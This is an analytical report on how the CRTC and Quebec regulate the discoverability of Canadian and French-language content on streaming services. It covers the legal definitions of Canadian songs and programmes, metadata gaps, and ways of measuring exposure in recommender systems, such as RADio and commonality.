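This approach is weak because the company proposes its own commitments and knows far more than the CRTC about what its system would do anyway. If its data showed that Canadian impressions were already heading for 9%, it could promise 9% without changing anything. The last stage makes such a promise more attractive, because a company that meets all its targets may escape further rules. The CRTC has some protection because it settles the conditions itself, after a consultation in which producers and rival companies can object. It can also compare one service's offer with another's, provided the services count impressions in roughly the same way.

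Streaming services currently have no shared, accepted method for measuring discoverability, which is the CRTC's main reason for calling industry-wide targets premature. The CRTC also found that companies don't all use standard definitions of what is Canadian, so some songs or films in a "Canadian" playlist may not qualify under the regulations. Suppose two services each report that 20% of their impressions are Canadian. One might count a title each time the page loads, even if it's far down the page, and include any film shot in Vancouver. The other might count only titles that appeared on the screen, and only certified Canadian productions. The second service would have to do much more to meet the same 20% target.

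This is a good argument against setting a common target in 2026, but a weaker one for delaying agreement on a common way of counting. One commissioner, Bram Abramson, dissented because the CRTC put off the work on shared metadata. The European experience partly supports the CRTC, however. Years ago the EU set a target for catalogue share, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of what people see. Canada has avoided that mistake, but will have no target for several years.

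The same policy does set an exact figure for financial contributions, based on revenue, which accountants already measure. Corporate groups with at least $100 million in annual Canadian broadcasting revenue are to pay 1.55% of their audiovisual revenue into a fund for "services of exceptional importance", such as channels for Indigenous communities. The public broadcaster is exempt.

### What the parties wanted

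Participants at the hearing generally agreed that offering Canadian works isn't enough if audiences never see them, but they disagreed over how much the CRTC should require.

Several Canadian groups wanted requirements that the CRTC could enforce. They included TLN Media Group, a multicultural broadcaster, and the Shaw Rocket Fund, which finances children's programmes. The Directors Guild of Canada wanted platforms to report their discoverability strategies to the CRTC, including how their recommendations make content visible. Others proposed priority for Canadian programmes on landing pages and in search results, buttons for Canadian services on remote controls, and access to data so that outsiders could judge whether the measures worked.

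Creators disagreed about funding promotion. The Documentary Organization of Canada and the Independent Broadcast Group, an alliance of smaller broadcasters, wanted a way to fund it. The Directors Guild and the public broadcaster, CBC, were wary of anything that would take money away from making programmes. This is a practical case of the trade-off between supply and visibility, since a dollar spent promoting a finished documentary isn't available to shoot the next one.

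Foreign streaming companies generally opposed prescriptive duties and argued that they already make Canadian content easy to find. If the CRTC insisted on requirements, they preferred ones tailored to each platform over a general regulation.

Some of the big Canadian companies took much the same line. The cable companies Rogers and Cogeco opposed prescriptive rules and preferred to leave discoverability to the market. Bell wanted principles, and CBC supported obligations with flexibility in how to meet them. The Independent Broadcast Group complained that cable and satellite distributors favour their own channels over independent ones, while Rogers, Bell and Quebecor replied that rules on channel placement make it harder for them to serve customers and compete. Companies that control a screen, whether a Netflix home page or a cable guide, tend to want discretion over it, while those that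 depend on someone else's tend to want rules. The dispute therefore doesn't divide neatly between Canadian and American companies.

The CRTC's framework is closest to the Independent Broadcast Group's proposal of a set of principles followed by specific obligations for each platform. It also matches the foreign companies' second choice. Both camps could accept tailored conditions because tailoring postpones their disagreement about what the conditions should require. For the Directors Guild, a condition could be a number that the CRTC enforces, while a foreign platform might hope that it will describe what the platform already does.

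### Quebec reserves the right to set a number

Quebec's legislature passed its discoverability law, Bill 109, on 12 December 2025. The law gives individuals a right to discover original French-language culture, whereas the federal Act sets aims for a broadcasting system. The larger practical difference is who chooses the target. The CRTC will ask each company for a commitment and may consider a common standard some years later. Quebec's government can set quantities or proportions of French-language content by regulation. The Quebec law gives it 18 months to make the regulations, which means until June 2027 if counted from the vote.

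A proportion set by regulation is attractive because everyone can know it in advance, it applies equally to competitors, and no company can negotiate it down in private. But it also revives the CRTC's problem of making measurements comparable. This is easier for Quebec because listeners can identify most French songs by ear, whereas a song's Canadian status depends on who wrote and performed it. The harder choice for Quebec is whether to apply the proportion to the catalogue, to what each user sees or to what people play. Applying it to what each user sees would shape the ranking, just as a similar CRTC target would.

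Quebec's law is also broader than the CRTC's conditions, since it puts duties on makers of connected devices as well as on streaming platforms. The CRTC encourages the promotion of local apps on smart televisions, but its conditions apply to companies that run broadcasting or streaming businesses.

The law also allows substitute measures, so a company can meet its obligations in another way. A service that specialises in Japanese animation, for instance, might have few French-language originals to offer and could propose something else. This would bring Quebec's system closer to the federal one, with a general rule for most companies and tailored arrangements for the rest. The danger is that tailored arrangements become the norm. Much will depend on whether a substitute has to do as much for discoverability as the duty it replaces, or only has to benefit French-language culture in some way,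 as a grant to a film festival easily would.

A streaming service with listeners in Montreal may have to answer to both the federal and Quebec governments, if Quebec's power to regulate streaming survives the constitutional dispute over it. Some songs would count toward both governments' targets. Suppose Quebec required 30 of every 100 songs displayed in the province to be in French, and a service had committed to the CRTC that 25 would be Canadian. The service could meet both targets in 30 places by displaying 25 French-language songs from Canada and five from France. If all its French-language songs came from France and all its Canadian songs were in English, it would need 55 places. A company that wanted to change its ranking as little as possible would therefore favour French-language Canadian songs, which would help Quebec's French-language singers but not its English-language bands.

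As of early December 2026, Quebec appears not to have published a draft regulation setting the quantities or proportions. The 30% figure that Plante reported in September was a Parti Québécois promise from the provincial election campaign.

### The federal timetable

The federal process is also running late. An early version of the CRTC's *Regulatory plan to modernize Canada's broadcasting framework* (2023) aimed to start putting the new system into effect in late 2025, including conditions for individual streaming services. The discoverability policy came out only in May 2026, and the law firm Cassels noted that it imposed no immediate obligations. *CRTC establishes new frameworks for discoverability and Canadian programming expenditures*, a summary by the law firm Blakes, gave fall 2026 as the planned date for the consultation on tailored conditions.

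In June the government told the CRTC to back down from tripling what foreign streamers pay towards Canadian content, according to ABC News' *Canadian government tells regulator to back off charging streamers like Netflix more* (2026). On 26 August the CRTC confirmed that it would still go ahead with discoverability rules and determine how each streamer must make Canadian content available and visible. It did so even though American objections to such rules had helped to end trade talks between the two countries. BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026) reported that the CRTC was still finalising the dates. Unifor (2026), a union that represents media workers, applauded the decision and urged the government to move ahead with the payments too.

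The CRTC does not appear to have announced those dates since, or published a notice opening the consultation on tailored conditions. Geist (2026), in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy*, pointed out on 10 November that the government still hadn't released the policy direction it had promised the CRTC five months earlier. Public discussion of that direction has mostly concerned money, but the delay could also hold up progress on discoverability, since the CRTC may not want to set tailored conditions before it sees the direction.

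Even if the CRTC held its consultation and issued the conditions during 2027, three years of measurement and reporting would put the first full review in 2030 or later, at least seven years after Parliament passed the Act. Nordicity's study, which came out too late for the May decision, will be part of the evidence in the consultation. So will any baseline figures the companies have gathered by then, but to produce them the companies must first identify which songs and films in their catalogues are Canadian.

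## Deciding which works count, and labelling them

A recommender can promote Canadian songs only if its data marks them as Canadian. Suppose engineers at a music service add a bonus for Canadian songs to the scoring formula. The bonus goes to every song with a "yes" in one field of the catalogue, however carefully or carelessly someone filled it in. If the catalogue holds 100 Canadian songs, and the service has marked 80 of them plus 20 American ones, the formula will push up the 20 American songs and do nothing for the 20 Canadian ones that the service missed. The company's report to the regulator will repeat the mistake, because it relies on the same field. (Researchers who studied the music service Deezer got a different answer about local music when they changed the labels.)

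Filling in that field requires a legal definition of an eligible work and a way to record whether each song or film meets it. Canada has had definitions for decades but is only starting to record which works meet them.

### Songs: who wrote and performed them

Canadian radio stations use a test called MAPL. In *The MAPL system*, the CRTC lists four criteria, and a song generally has to meet two of them:

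- Music: a Canadian composed all of it.
- Artist: a Canadian is the main performer.
- Performance: the musicians recorded a live performance wholly in Canada, or performed there for a live Canadian broadcast.
- Lyrics: a Canadian wrote all of them.

The test is based on Canadian songwriting and performance, not on a song's sound, subject or language. The famous recording of "Hallelujah" by Jeff Buckley, a Californian, passes because Leonard Cohen of Montreal wrote the music and the words.

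The classic failure is Bryan Adams's "(Everything I Do) I Do It for You", a huge hit in 1991. Adams is Canadian, so the song met the artist criterion. But he wrote it with Robert John "Mutt" Lange and Michael Kamen, who are not Canadian, and recorded it outside Canada, so it missed the other three. If Adams had written all the lyrics and left all the music to Lange and Kamen, it would have passed.

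The CRTC later added an exception for collaborations. A song recorded after 1 September 1991 can count if it meets the artist or performance criterion and a Canadian who worked with a non-Canadian gets at least half the credit for both music and lyrics. Adams's single came out that June, so the exception doesn't cover it. The exception also doesn't cover many newer songs, since pop songs often have several writers. If a Toronto singer splits the credit equally with one Swedish producer, the song qualifies. If a second Swede joins and each writer gets a third, the song no longer counts unless the singer recorded it in Canada. According to The Griff, a student newspaper, an album by the Toronto-born singer The Weeknd had too many foreign collaborators to qualify.

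MAPL treats citizens as Canadian wherever they live, along with permanent residents and anyone who lived in Canada for the six months before contributing to the song. A Canadian singer who moves to Los Angeles therefore still meets the artist criterion, but will probably work with American writers in American studios, which makes the songs less likely to meet the other three criteria. Participants in the CRTC's *Industry Discussions on Canadian Content Definitions for the Audio Sector* wanted more flexibility for Canadians who work internationally. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB, 2025) asked for a simpler definition, closer to the way listeners and streaming platforms decide what is Canadian.

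According to the encyclopedia entry *Canadian content*, the CRTC proposed in December 2022 to drop the performance criterion and require only that Canadians write at least half of the music or lyrics. The CRTC was still considering the definition in May 2026. In September, *What's the CRTC even doing?* (Cridland, 2026) quoted the president of Stingray Radio, who said that "absolutely nothing has happened" in the year since the hearings on modernising radio's content rules.

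### Films and programmes: points and copyright

For films and television, the CRTC (2025) adopted a new definition of a Canadian program in November 2025. Until new regulations bring it into effect, the CRTC is still applying the old test, which generally requires 6 points out of 10.

Under the new test, a live-action production earns two points each for a Canadian director, screenwriter and showrunner (the person in creative charge of a series), and one each for jobs such as lead performer, composer and picture editor. It needs at least 60% of the points available for the jobs it uses. In one of the CRTC's examples, a production uses seven jobs worth nine points. With a Canadian director, screenwriter and first lead, it scores 5 out of 9, or 55.6%, and fails. Adding a Canadian composer raises the score to 66.7%, and it passes. A Canadian company must also produce the work, and at least 75%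 of the spending on services must go to Canadians. A similar rule applies to post-production.

The threshold for a co-production depends on how much of the copyright Canadians own, which must be at least 20%. If they own more than half, the threshold is 60%. If they own half or less, it rises to 80%, and both the director and the screenwriter must be Canadian. The nine-point production would need six points if Canadians owned 51% of the copyright, and eight if they owned 50%. The CRTC is accepting less Canadian ownership in return for more Canadian creative jobs, so a series can count as fully Canadian towards a target while foreign partners hold 80% of the copyright.

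The story matters much less. A production can earn one bonus point for identifiably Canadian characters and settings, one for adapting a Canadian book, and one for using mostly Canadian existing music. None of these is compulsory, so a Canadian team's film about ancient Rome can qualify. A Hollywood studio's film normally can't, even if it is about Toronto.

Several groups had told the CRTC that cultural criteria were too subjective, and the Indigenous Screen Office feared that the criteria would restrict Indigenous storytelling. IATSE, a union of stage and screen workers, replied that other countries use criteria that are easy to verify, such as where the story takes place. The optional point is a reasonable compromise for deciding who gets certified, but it suits discoverability less well. The CRTC's opinion research shows that Canadian viewers care about locations, actors and stories,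 so a viewer who wants "something Canadian" may have the Toronto film in mind.

### European works and French originals

The AVMSD's definition of a European work also depends on the people and companies behind it. The work must come from the EU or from another European country that has joined the Council of Europe's convention on cross-border television. It must be made mainly by people who live in those countries. A producer based there must also have made it, controlled the production or, in some co-productions, paid most of the cost. Britain belongs to the convention, so its series still count after Brexit. A streaming service in Portugal could therefore meet much of its 30% quota with English-language dramas from London.

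Quebec's category of original French-language works rewards the use of French, wherever the creators come from. Dubbed works aren't considered original, so an American film dubbed into French in Montreal doesn't count.

On scheduled television, foreign programmes dubbed in Canada count partly as Canadian. The broadcaster gets a Canadian credit for 33% of a programme's length if it was dubbed from English into French, and 50% if it was dubbed from a language such as Korean. The CRTC kept these credits to support the dubbing industry, but they don't extend to on-demand services, where a dubbed foreign film counts as foreign.

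| Definition | What it mainly rewards | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian song (MAPL) | Songwriting and performance by Canadians | A Californian's version of a Leonard Cohen song | A Canadian's song with two equal foreign co-writers, recorded abroad |
| Canadian program (2025 definition) | Jobs, creative control and some ownership for Canadians | A Canadian team's film about ancient Rome | A Hollywood studio's film about Toronto |
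| European work (AVMSD) | Production by people and companies in Europe | An English-language drama from London | A Spanish-language drama from Mexico |
| Original French-language work (Quebec) | Creation in French | A pop song from Paris | An English-language song from Montreal; an American film dubbed into French |

### Creators without a certificate

In Freezenet's *Digital First Creators, Consumers, Left Out of CRTC Cancon Consultations*, Drew Wilson argues that because screen space is limited, a rule that promotes certified works pushes down everything else, including uncertified videos by Canadians. Wilson adds that certification is so convoluted that almost no online creator would qualify. Wilson contrasts *Gotta Love Trump*, a documentary that counts as Canadian, with an Amazon series about the Toronto Maple Leafs that doesn't.

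The new definition helps with part of this. Someone in Halifax who writes, directs and presents a video alone would score five points out of five. But a Canadian production company has to make the programme, and the CRTC defines such a company as one whose main business is producing for television or for theatrical, industrial or educational markets. Read literally, that definition excludes a company that produces only for YouTube.

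Wilson's argument assumes that YouTube and TikTok will have to favour certified works. The Broadcasting Act excludes users' uploads unless regulations bring them in, so for now the argument is a warning about how regulators might extend the rules. Extending them to cover uploads without changing the company requirement would be a serious problem.

### Works made with AI

Under the CRTC's 2025 policy, humans should fill the key creative positions and keep creative control, though they may use AI as a tool. The Independent Broadcast Group had argued that AI-generated material shouldn't affect certification if the people using the tool are Canadian. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, said it was impractical to determine the nationality of an AI system's output. The CRTC avoids that question by looking only at the people.

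It leaves some details open, and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault notes in *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026) that the CRTC did not adopt a detailed regime for AI. For example, the production that scored 5 out of 9 might replace a foreign composer with an AI system. If the CRTC treats the composer's job as unused, the job drops out of the calculation and the score becomes 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, which is enough to pass. If the job still counts, the production fails as before. Counting the job fits better with the CRTC's commitment to human creators, but the CRTC has no explicit rule on the point.

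The treatment of AI-generated music is less settled. A song generated entirely by AI has no Canadian composer, lyricist or performer, so it should fail MAPL. But if a Canadian sings an AI-written song live in a Canadian studio, it could meet the artist and performance criteria and pass. A test based only on language is the most vulnerable to AI-generated music, since software can produce French songs in any quantity. Quebec will have to decide whether its regulations exclude such songs.

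Some of the labels needed to exclude AI-generated works are appearing anyway. Several major music organisations launched a labelling system for AI-generated content in July, according to AFP's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Tidal to ban AI-generated music in December* (2026) reported that Spotify and Apple Music only label such music, whereas Tidal was about to ban it.

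### The missing link between certificates and catalogues

Films and programmes already have identifiers somewhat like a book's ISBN, mainly the International Standard Audiovisual Number (ISAN) and the codes of the Entertainment Identifier Registry (EIDR). However, Apple, the telecommunications company TELUS and the Canadian Media Producers Association told the CRTC (2026) that no trusted source links these identifiers to Canadian certification. A streaming service may be able to identify a Toronto thriller exactly but not know whether it is officially Canadian. Several companies said that they therefore decide for themselves what to promote as Canadian.

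These private judgements are a poor basis for a common target, even though they may suit viewers well. Few people would be annoyed if a service put the Maple Leafs series in its Canadian row.

How hard it is to collect the missing metadata depends on how qualifying works are defined. Nordicity distinguishes descriptive metadata, such as title and language, from ownership and rights data and from the mood or genre tags that help a recommender. Quebec's test mostly requires descriptive metadata. MAPL requires data on who wrote what share of a song, which comes from rights records and is much harder to collect.

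Apple, Amazon and Google said they would welcome better metadata but warned that duties to supply it could be burdensome and interfere with their deals with rights holders. Amazon was willing to join a working group. The CRTC has decided to set one up for film and television, with voluntary membership, and has promised details "in the near future". It is handling music separately.

### Abramson's dissent

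Commissioner Bram Abramson supported the general direction of the CRTC's discoverability policy but dissented because it left this work until later. Abramson observed that software can now identify a song from a few hummed notes, yet the people who build such systems have no data feed showing which songs are Canadian. Abramson called this a coordination failure. Each company has to work out its own labels when they could all share one set.

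Abramson's main argument was that labels should be agreed before the CRTC sets each company's conditions. Otherwise, Abramson warned, companies would build their reports around their own definitions and measures. The CRTC would be negotiating with each platform separately, on terms that neither creators nor the public could compare, and difficult questions would end up in those negotiations. Fixing the labels later would also mean recalculating every company's baseline.

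Abramson would have started three things at once:

1. An information request, with answers due in 45 days and mostly public. Companies would state which data fields they would use to report on Canadian content, and whether they have fields for other attributes, such as Indigenous or French-language work. They would also comment on turning the CRTC's list of certified programmes into a machine-readable file with identifiers such as ISAN and EIDR, and on the format they would prefer.
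2. A Broadcasting Data Working Group, created by extending a committee that the CRTC already runs for telecommunications. This might take as little as a change to the committee's guidelines and the appointment of a staff member as chair.
3. Six reports within three years, three on film and television and three on audio. In each sector, the first would cover how to label works, the second how to measure consumption, and the third how to measure availability and discoverability.

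The majority considered common requirements premature, out of concern that early standards can lock in mistakes before anyone understands the systems well enough. Abramson acknowledged this concern but replied that companies would only have to describe what they already do under the information request, and that the working group could revise its standards. Abramson also conceded that large companies might dominate the group or slow it down.

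Abramson is right that labels should come before baselines, and the information request would have cost little. But the proposed timetable seems unlikely to have made targets comparable from the start. If the request had gone out in May 2026, the report on labelling films and programmes would have been due by May 2027, possibly in time for the first conditions, and the report on measuring their discoverability would have followed in 2029. The audio reports couldn't begin on schedule, because the first was due nine months after the CRTC settled the definition of a Canadian song. Companies would still have needed their own provisional measures for a couple of years, though they would at least have been counting the same films.

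### The CRTC's list of Canadian songs

On 29 October 2026, the CRTC launched a free, downloadable database of Canadian songs for broadcasters, artists and the public. According to the CRTC (2026), it brings together information that stations previously had to find in several industry sources. The first release covers a large selection of popular Canadian songs, and the CRTC will regularly add new releases, older songs and more music in French, Indigenous and other languages. Alan Cross welcomed the database in Global News' *This is long overdue*.

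The CRTC's *Ongoing Support for the Data Management Tool and Data Enrichment Processes* describes software that collects writers' shares of the rights and matches them using standard codes for recordings, compositions and people. CRTC staff then review each song's Canadian status, its language and whether the artist is new, before publishing the data that isn't protected. Keeping the writers' shares is sensible because, if the CRTC ever changes MAPL, it could work out the new status of many songs without collecting everything again.

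The list is mainly a tool for radio. Blake (2026), in *CRTC Builds a Free Song List for Canadian Radio. Is It Needed?*, pointed out that nothing in the announcement changes what people hear on Spotify or Apple Music. The list is also small by streaming standards. In an earlier contract notice, *Advance Contract Award Notice (ACAN)*, the CRTC planned for about 35,000 titles over three years, with an option to reach 50,000. Spotify receives more than three times as many new tracks in a day, though most of those aren't Canadian and few people will ever play them.

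A streaming service could still use the list to label the songs on it, but it couldn't treat a missing song as foreign. The missing songs are also likely to be the ones that most need help. If the service gave a bonus only to listed songs, most of it would go to artists who already have an audience, and a new singer from Moncton would get nothing until the CRTC's staff got to the song.

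## Choosing the quantity to measure

Once a music service has labelled its eligible songs, it can count how many it stocks, how many it displays, how often people click on them and how much people listen to them. The service can often raise one of these numbers without raising the others, so it will work on whichever one the regulator chooses.

### Four basic measures

| Measure | Formula | What it captures | Who controls it | What it misses |
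|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue share | Eligible titles ÷ all titles | What people could find if they looked | The company, through licensing; on open platforms, whoever uploads | Whether anyone sees the titles |
| Exposure share | Impressions of eligible works ÷ all impressions, each weighted by the attention its position gets | What the service puts in front of people | The company, through ranking and page design | Whether people like what they see |
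| Click-through rate | Clicks on eligible works ÷ impressions of eligible works | How well the works suit the people who see them | The company, through targeting and artwork; users, through taste | How many people see the works |
| Consumption share | Plays (or minutes) of eligible works ÷ all plays (or minutes) | What people actually watch or hear | Mostly users, choosing from what the company offers | What people would have played if they had seen it |

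Click-through rate is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose a service shows French songs 10,000 times and gets 200 clicks, a rate of 2%. It then shows them only 1,000 times, to people who already love French music, and gets 80 clicks. The rate rises to 8%, but French songs get 120 fewer clicks. A target for this rate would reward the service for showing French songs only to their existing fans. Nordicity treats the rate as a diagnostic tool, because many impressions with few clicks suggest a problem with the artwork or the placement.

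The rate also helps to explain how exposure turns into listening. Let E be the eligible works' share of impressions, a their click-through rate and b the rate for everything else. Then, for clicks that follow an impression:

Eligible share of clicks = (E × a) ÷ (E × a + (1 − E) × b)

If eligible works get 10% of impressions, and users click on 2% of those impressions and 4% of the rest, eligible works get about 5% of clicks. Doubling their share of impressions to 20% would raise this to 11% if the click rates stayed the same. But the click rate for eligible works would probably fall, because the extra impressions would go to people less interested in them. If it fell to 1.2%, eligible works would get only 7% of clicks.

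Nordicity considers regulating consumption neither practical nor desirable, because audiences decide what to play, but the CRTC leaves room for consumption targets. Consumption figures also depend on whose data they include. The Canada Media Fund (CMF) allocates money to broadcasters based partly on an audience measure. According to the CMF's *Perspectives* (2026), this measure uses only data from the ratings company Numeris, so viewing on streaming platforms doesn't count.

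### Where the works appear

Suppose a page has ten slots and three of them hold eligible works. A simple count gives 30% wherever those three are. But people look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so researchers give each rank r a weight w(r) for the attention it is likely to get:

Exposure share = sum of w(r) over the eligible slots ÷ sum of w(r) over all slots

A common choice is w(r) = 1/log₂(1 + r). Rank 1 has a weight of 1, rank 3 a weight of 0.5 and rank 10 a weight of 0.29, and all ten weights add up to 4.54. If the eligible works are at ranks 8 to 10, their weights total 0.91 and their exposure share is about 20%. If they are at ranks 1 to 3, their weights total 2.13 and their share is about 47%.

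Another common choice, w(r) = 1/r, falls more steeply and gives 11% and 63% for the same two pages. The choice of formula can decide whether a company complies. With the eligible works at ranks 4 to 6, the exposure share is 26% under the first formula and 21% under the second, so the page would meet a 25% target only under the first.

A regulator can estimate the weights from user behavior. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the weight of a position as the fraction of users who examine the item there, and mentions eye-tracking and swap experiments as ways to measure it. In a swap experiment, the service switches the positions of two items for some users and checks how much clicks depend on the position rather than the item.

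Exposure is harder to measure on a film service's home page because the page is a grid rather than a single list. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) examines how exposure measures designed for single lists work on grids. France's broadcasting regulator and national film agency already use a more practical method from the French consultancy Arvester. According to Nordicity, Arvester scores each thumbnail on a home page from 0 to 100, based on its size and its distance from the top and left edges. An outsider can do this without the film service's data. But the score describes the page that a new user sees, before any personalisation, and leaves out search results. It is also hard to compare across services, because some home pages are much longer than others.

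Companies with full logs still have to decide what to log. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared six months of recommendations and clicks on a mobile news app. The app had recorded the lists it generated, but not whether they appeared on anyone's screen. When a user who had a recommendation list for that day clicked on an article, the article was on the list only 11% of the time. Headline sections accounted for 65% of all clicks. A regulator that counted exposure only in the personalised lists would have missed most of the routes by which people reached articles. Nordicity's proposed impression share avoids this problem by counting impressions on every surface, including rows, carousels and notifications.

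Park also found that the largest news category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Part of such a gap comes from small numbers, since someone who clicks five times can't spread those clicks over many categories. Park therefore randomly sampled as many of each user's recommendations as that user had clicks. Among the 251 users with enough data, the largest category's share was still about 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in the sampled recommendations. Exposure clearly can't be used to measure consumption, but comparisons of the two should use equal numbers of items.

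### What an average hides

An average exposure share of 20% can describe five listeners who each see some French songs, or one who sees nothing else and four who see none. A regulator who wants to tell these cases apart can set a minimum for each user, or count how many users the works reach:

| Exposure shares of five listeners | Mean of at least 20% | At least 10% for every listener | At least 10% for three listeners in five |
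|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 40%, 40%, 20%, 0%, 0% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

If a rule sets a target for the mean across users, the easiest way to comply is to find the people who already love French songs and show them more. The company loses little engagement, and people who don't come across French music now still won't.

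A minimum for every user prevents this but is hard to apply. Someone might open the app once and see four songs, and 10% of four is less than one. The regulator would have to measure over a month or so and leave out people who hardly use the service. A rule on reach is less strict, but the company will start with the users who are easiest to reach. Those left over may well be the teenagers the legislators had in mind, so the regulator might want a separate figure for each age group.

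Even "the mean" is ambiguous, because it can be taken over impressions or over users. Suppose one heavy user sees 800 songs, 200 of them French, and four light users see 50 songs each, none of them French. French songs make up 20% of all impressions, but the average of the five users' shares is 5%.

Averages can also hide differences between works. French songs could get 20% of exposure, with nearly all of it going to five famous artists. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the average attention per item in the worst-placed group by the average in the best-placed group. If songs in Indigenous languages got a tenth of the attention per song that French songs got, the ratio would be 0.1, even if the overall Canadian share was high.

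Per-user measures require data about individuals, but the company doesn't have to hand it over. It could report how many users fell into each band, such as 0 to 5% and 5 to 10%, and an auditor could check the calculation.

### Compared with what?

A 20% exposure share is high or low only in comparison with something, and there are several candidates.

For an engineer, the most natural benchmark is each user's past taste. If 5% of what a listener played last year was in French, 5% of the recommendations should be too. Researchers call this calibration. It respects what people have chosen and stops a system from neglecting a listener's less frequent interests. But in Quebec, calibrating recommendations to past listening would keep artists who sing in French at roughly their present 12% of plays, which Quebec's law is meant to change.

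The right point of comparison depends on the aim. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) describes three ways to measure a recommender's bias towards popular items: the overall popularity of what it recommends, how unevenly it spreads recommendations across items, and how far its recommendations differ in popularity from each user's own history. The paper uses the third, which suits its aim of matching each user's appetite for popular items. Matching recommendations to users' histories in this way would defeat Quebec's aim of making local culture easier to discover.

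Another possible reference is the catalogue. If 10% of the titles are French, French titles should get 10% of the exposure. A company can then lower its target by licensing fewer French titles, and a large number of foreign uploads would also lower it. A third possibility is the population, meaning either the audience or the creators. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) lists an estimate of "actual or potential content providers" as one possible target, along with equal exposure for every group and the mix of providers among relevant items. Using that mix would again tie the target largely to past taste, because streaming services estimate relevance mostly from past behaviour.

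Finally, a legislature can choose a number, such as the Parti Québécois's 30%. No technical method can derive the right share of French songs from a log file. Having a legislature choose it makes the decision openly political, which is an advantage because voters can argue about it.

### RADio: distance from a chosen mix

In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) built a general tool for measuring how far recommendations are from any chosen reference. They designed it for news, where editors worry about the mix of topics and viewpoints, but the mathematics works equally well for languages.

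The calculation starts with Q, the mix in the recommendations. For each category x, Q(x) is the exposure share defined above, usually with the weight 1/r. The reference mix is P, which can come from the user's reading history, the available articles or what other users see. A third mix, M, is halfway between them: M(x) = (P(x) + Q(x))/2. The score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

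Distance = √[½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))]

The sums run over all categories. The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

If the reference mix for the ten-slot page is 30% eligible and 70% other works, putting the eligible works at the bottom gives them an exposure share of 11% under 1/r weights and a distance from the reference of about 0.20. Putting them at the top gives a share of 63% and a distance of about 0.28. The second page is further from the reference even though its eligible works are much easier to find, because the distance increases whether eligible works get too much exposure or too little. For a rule that requires "at least 30%", the exposure share is a better measure. RADio is more useful when a policy concerns a whole mix, such as French, English, Indigenous and other languages, because it can summarise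 how far the whole mix is from the reference in one number.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues used it to restate five measures from *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), whose original versions used different scales and mostly ignored rank:

- Calibration compares the topics and difficulty of recommended articles with the user's reading history.
- Fragmentation compares the news events recommended to different users.
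- Activation compares how emotional the recommended and available articles are.
- Representation does the same for the political actors they mention.
- Alternative voices does the same for minority and majority voices.

Whether a high score is good depends on one's view of democracy. A news organisation that mainly wants to support personal development may accept high fragmentation, while one that wants a common public debate needs it to be low.

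They tested these measures on data from MSN News, comparing four neural recommenders with a ranking by popularity and a random selection. The neural systems' recommendations were closer to users' past topics, with distances of 0.57 to 0.58, against 0.65 for popularity and 0.66 for random selection. One neural system and the popularity ranking looked about equally fragmented until the measure was weighted by rank.

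The random selection had the highest distance on every measure, even from the supply of available articles. This is because RADio measures the distance for each list separately and then averages the results. A short random list can differ greatly from the supply, even if many such lists combined would resemble it. A regulator using RADio should therefore also look at the combined mix of articles across lists.

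The method also treats all categories as equally different, so it puts two left-wing parties as far apart as the far left and the far right. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had no way to check the software that labelled the articles' viewpoints. Language labels for songs should be easier to check.

Two later papers adapt the tool. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) switches off the rank weights to study candidate generation. *D-RDW* (2025) aims for a large distance from the available articles because its news dataset has an uneven balance of parties and sentiment. In both cases, the score is hard to interpret until someone has examined the reference and decided whether to move towards it or away from it.

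### Commonality: reaching everyone

*Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) draws on the public broadcasting principle that a whole population should share some cultural experiences. Its measure, commonality, is the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category of works that editors have chosen to promote.

They first estimate how far down the list a user looks. The probability of stopping at rank k is (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents patience. If γ is 0.8, a user reaches rank 3 with a probability of 64% and rank 8 with a probability of 21%. Recall at rank k is the fraction of all the works in the category that appear in the top k places. A user's familiarity, F, is the average recall over the possible stopping points:

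F = Σ (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) × recall at rank k

Commonality is then the product of F over all users:

C = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₘ

Commonality multiplies users' familiarities instead of averaging them, so a company can't compensate for the people it neglects by showing more to fans. If one of five users has a familiarity of 1 and the others have 0, the mean is 0.2 but the commonality is 0. If all five have 0.2, the mean is the same but the commonality is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032.

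In the 2022 test, Ferraro and colleagues ranked about twenty film recommenders by commonality for categories such as films by women and films from West Africa. They compared this ranking with rankings by accuracy, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was −0.45 for one accuracy measure and −0.50 for another, so systems that predicted individual taste more accurately tended to score lower on commonality.

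That finding didn't generalise. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) added music and books, and changed how it combined categories because a single category could dominate the old average. The correlation between commonality and the first accuracy measure was now −0.21 for films, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music. More accurate music systems therefore tended to have higher commonality, but this evidence is rough because it comes from only about a dozen systems. Personal taste and shared culture may conflict less than the first paper suggested.

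Commonality correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with a standard measure of variety within each list, although the extended paper presents it as distinct from existing measures. At 0.85, the two measures rank roughly 93% of pairs of systems in the same order. The stronger argument for commonality is that it penalises neglect of individual users, which an average of list variety doesn't.

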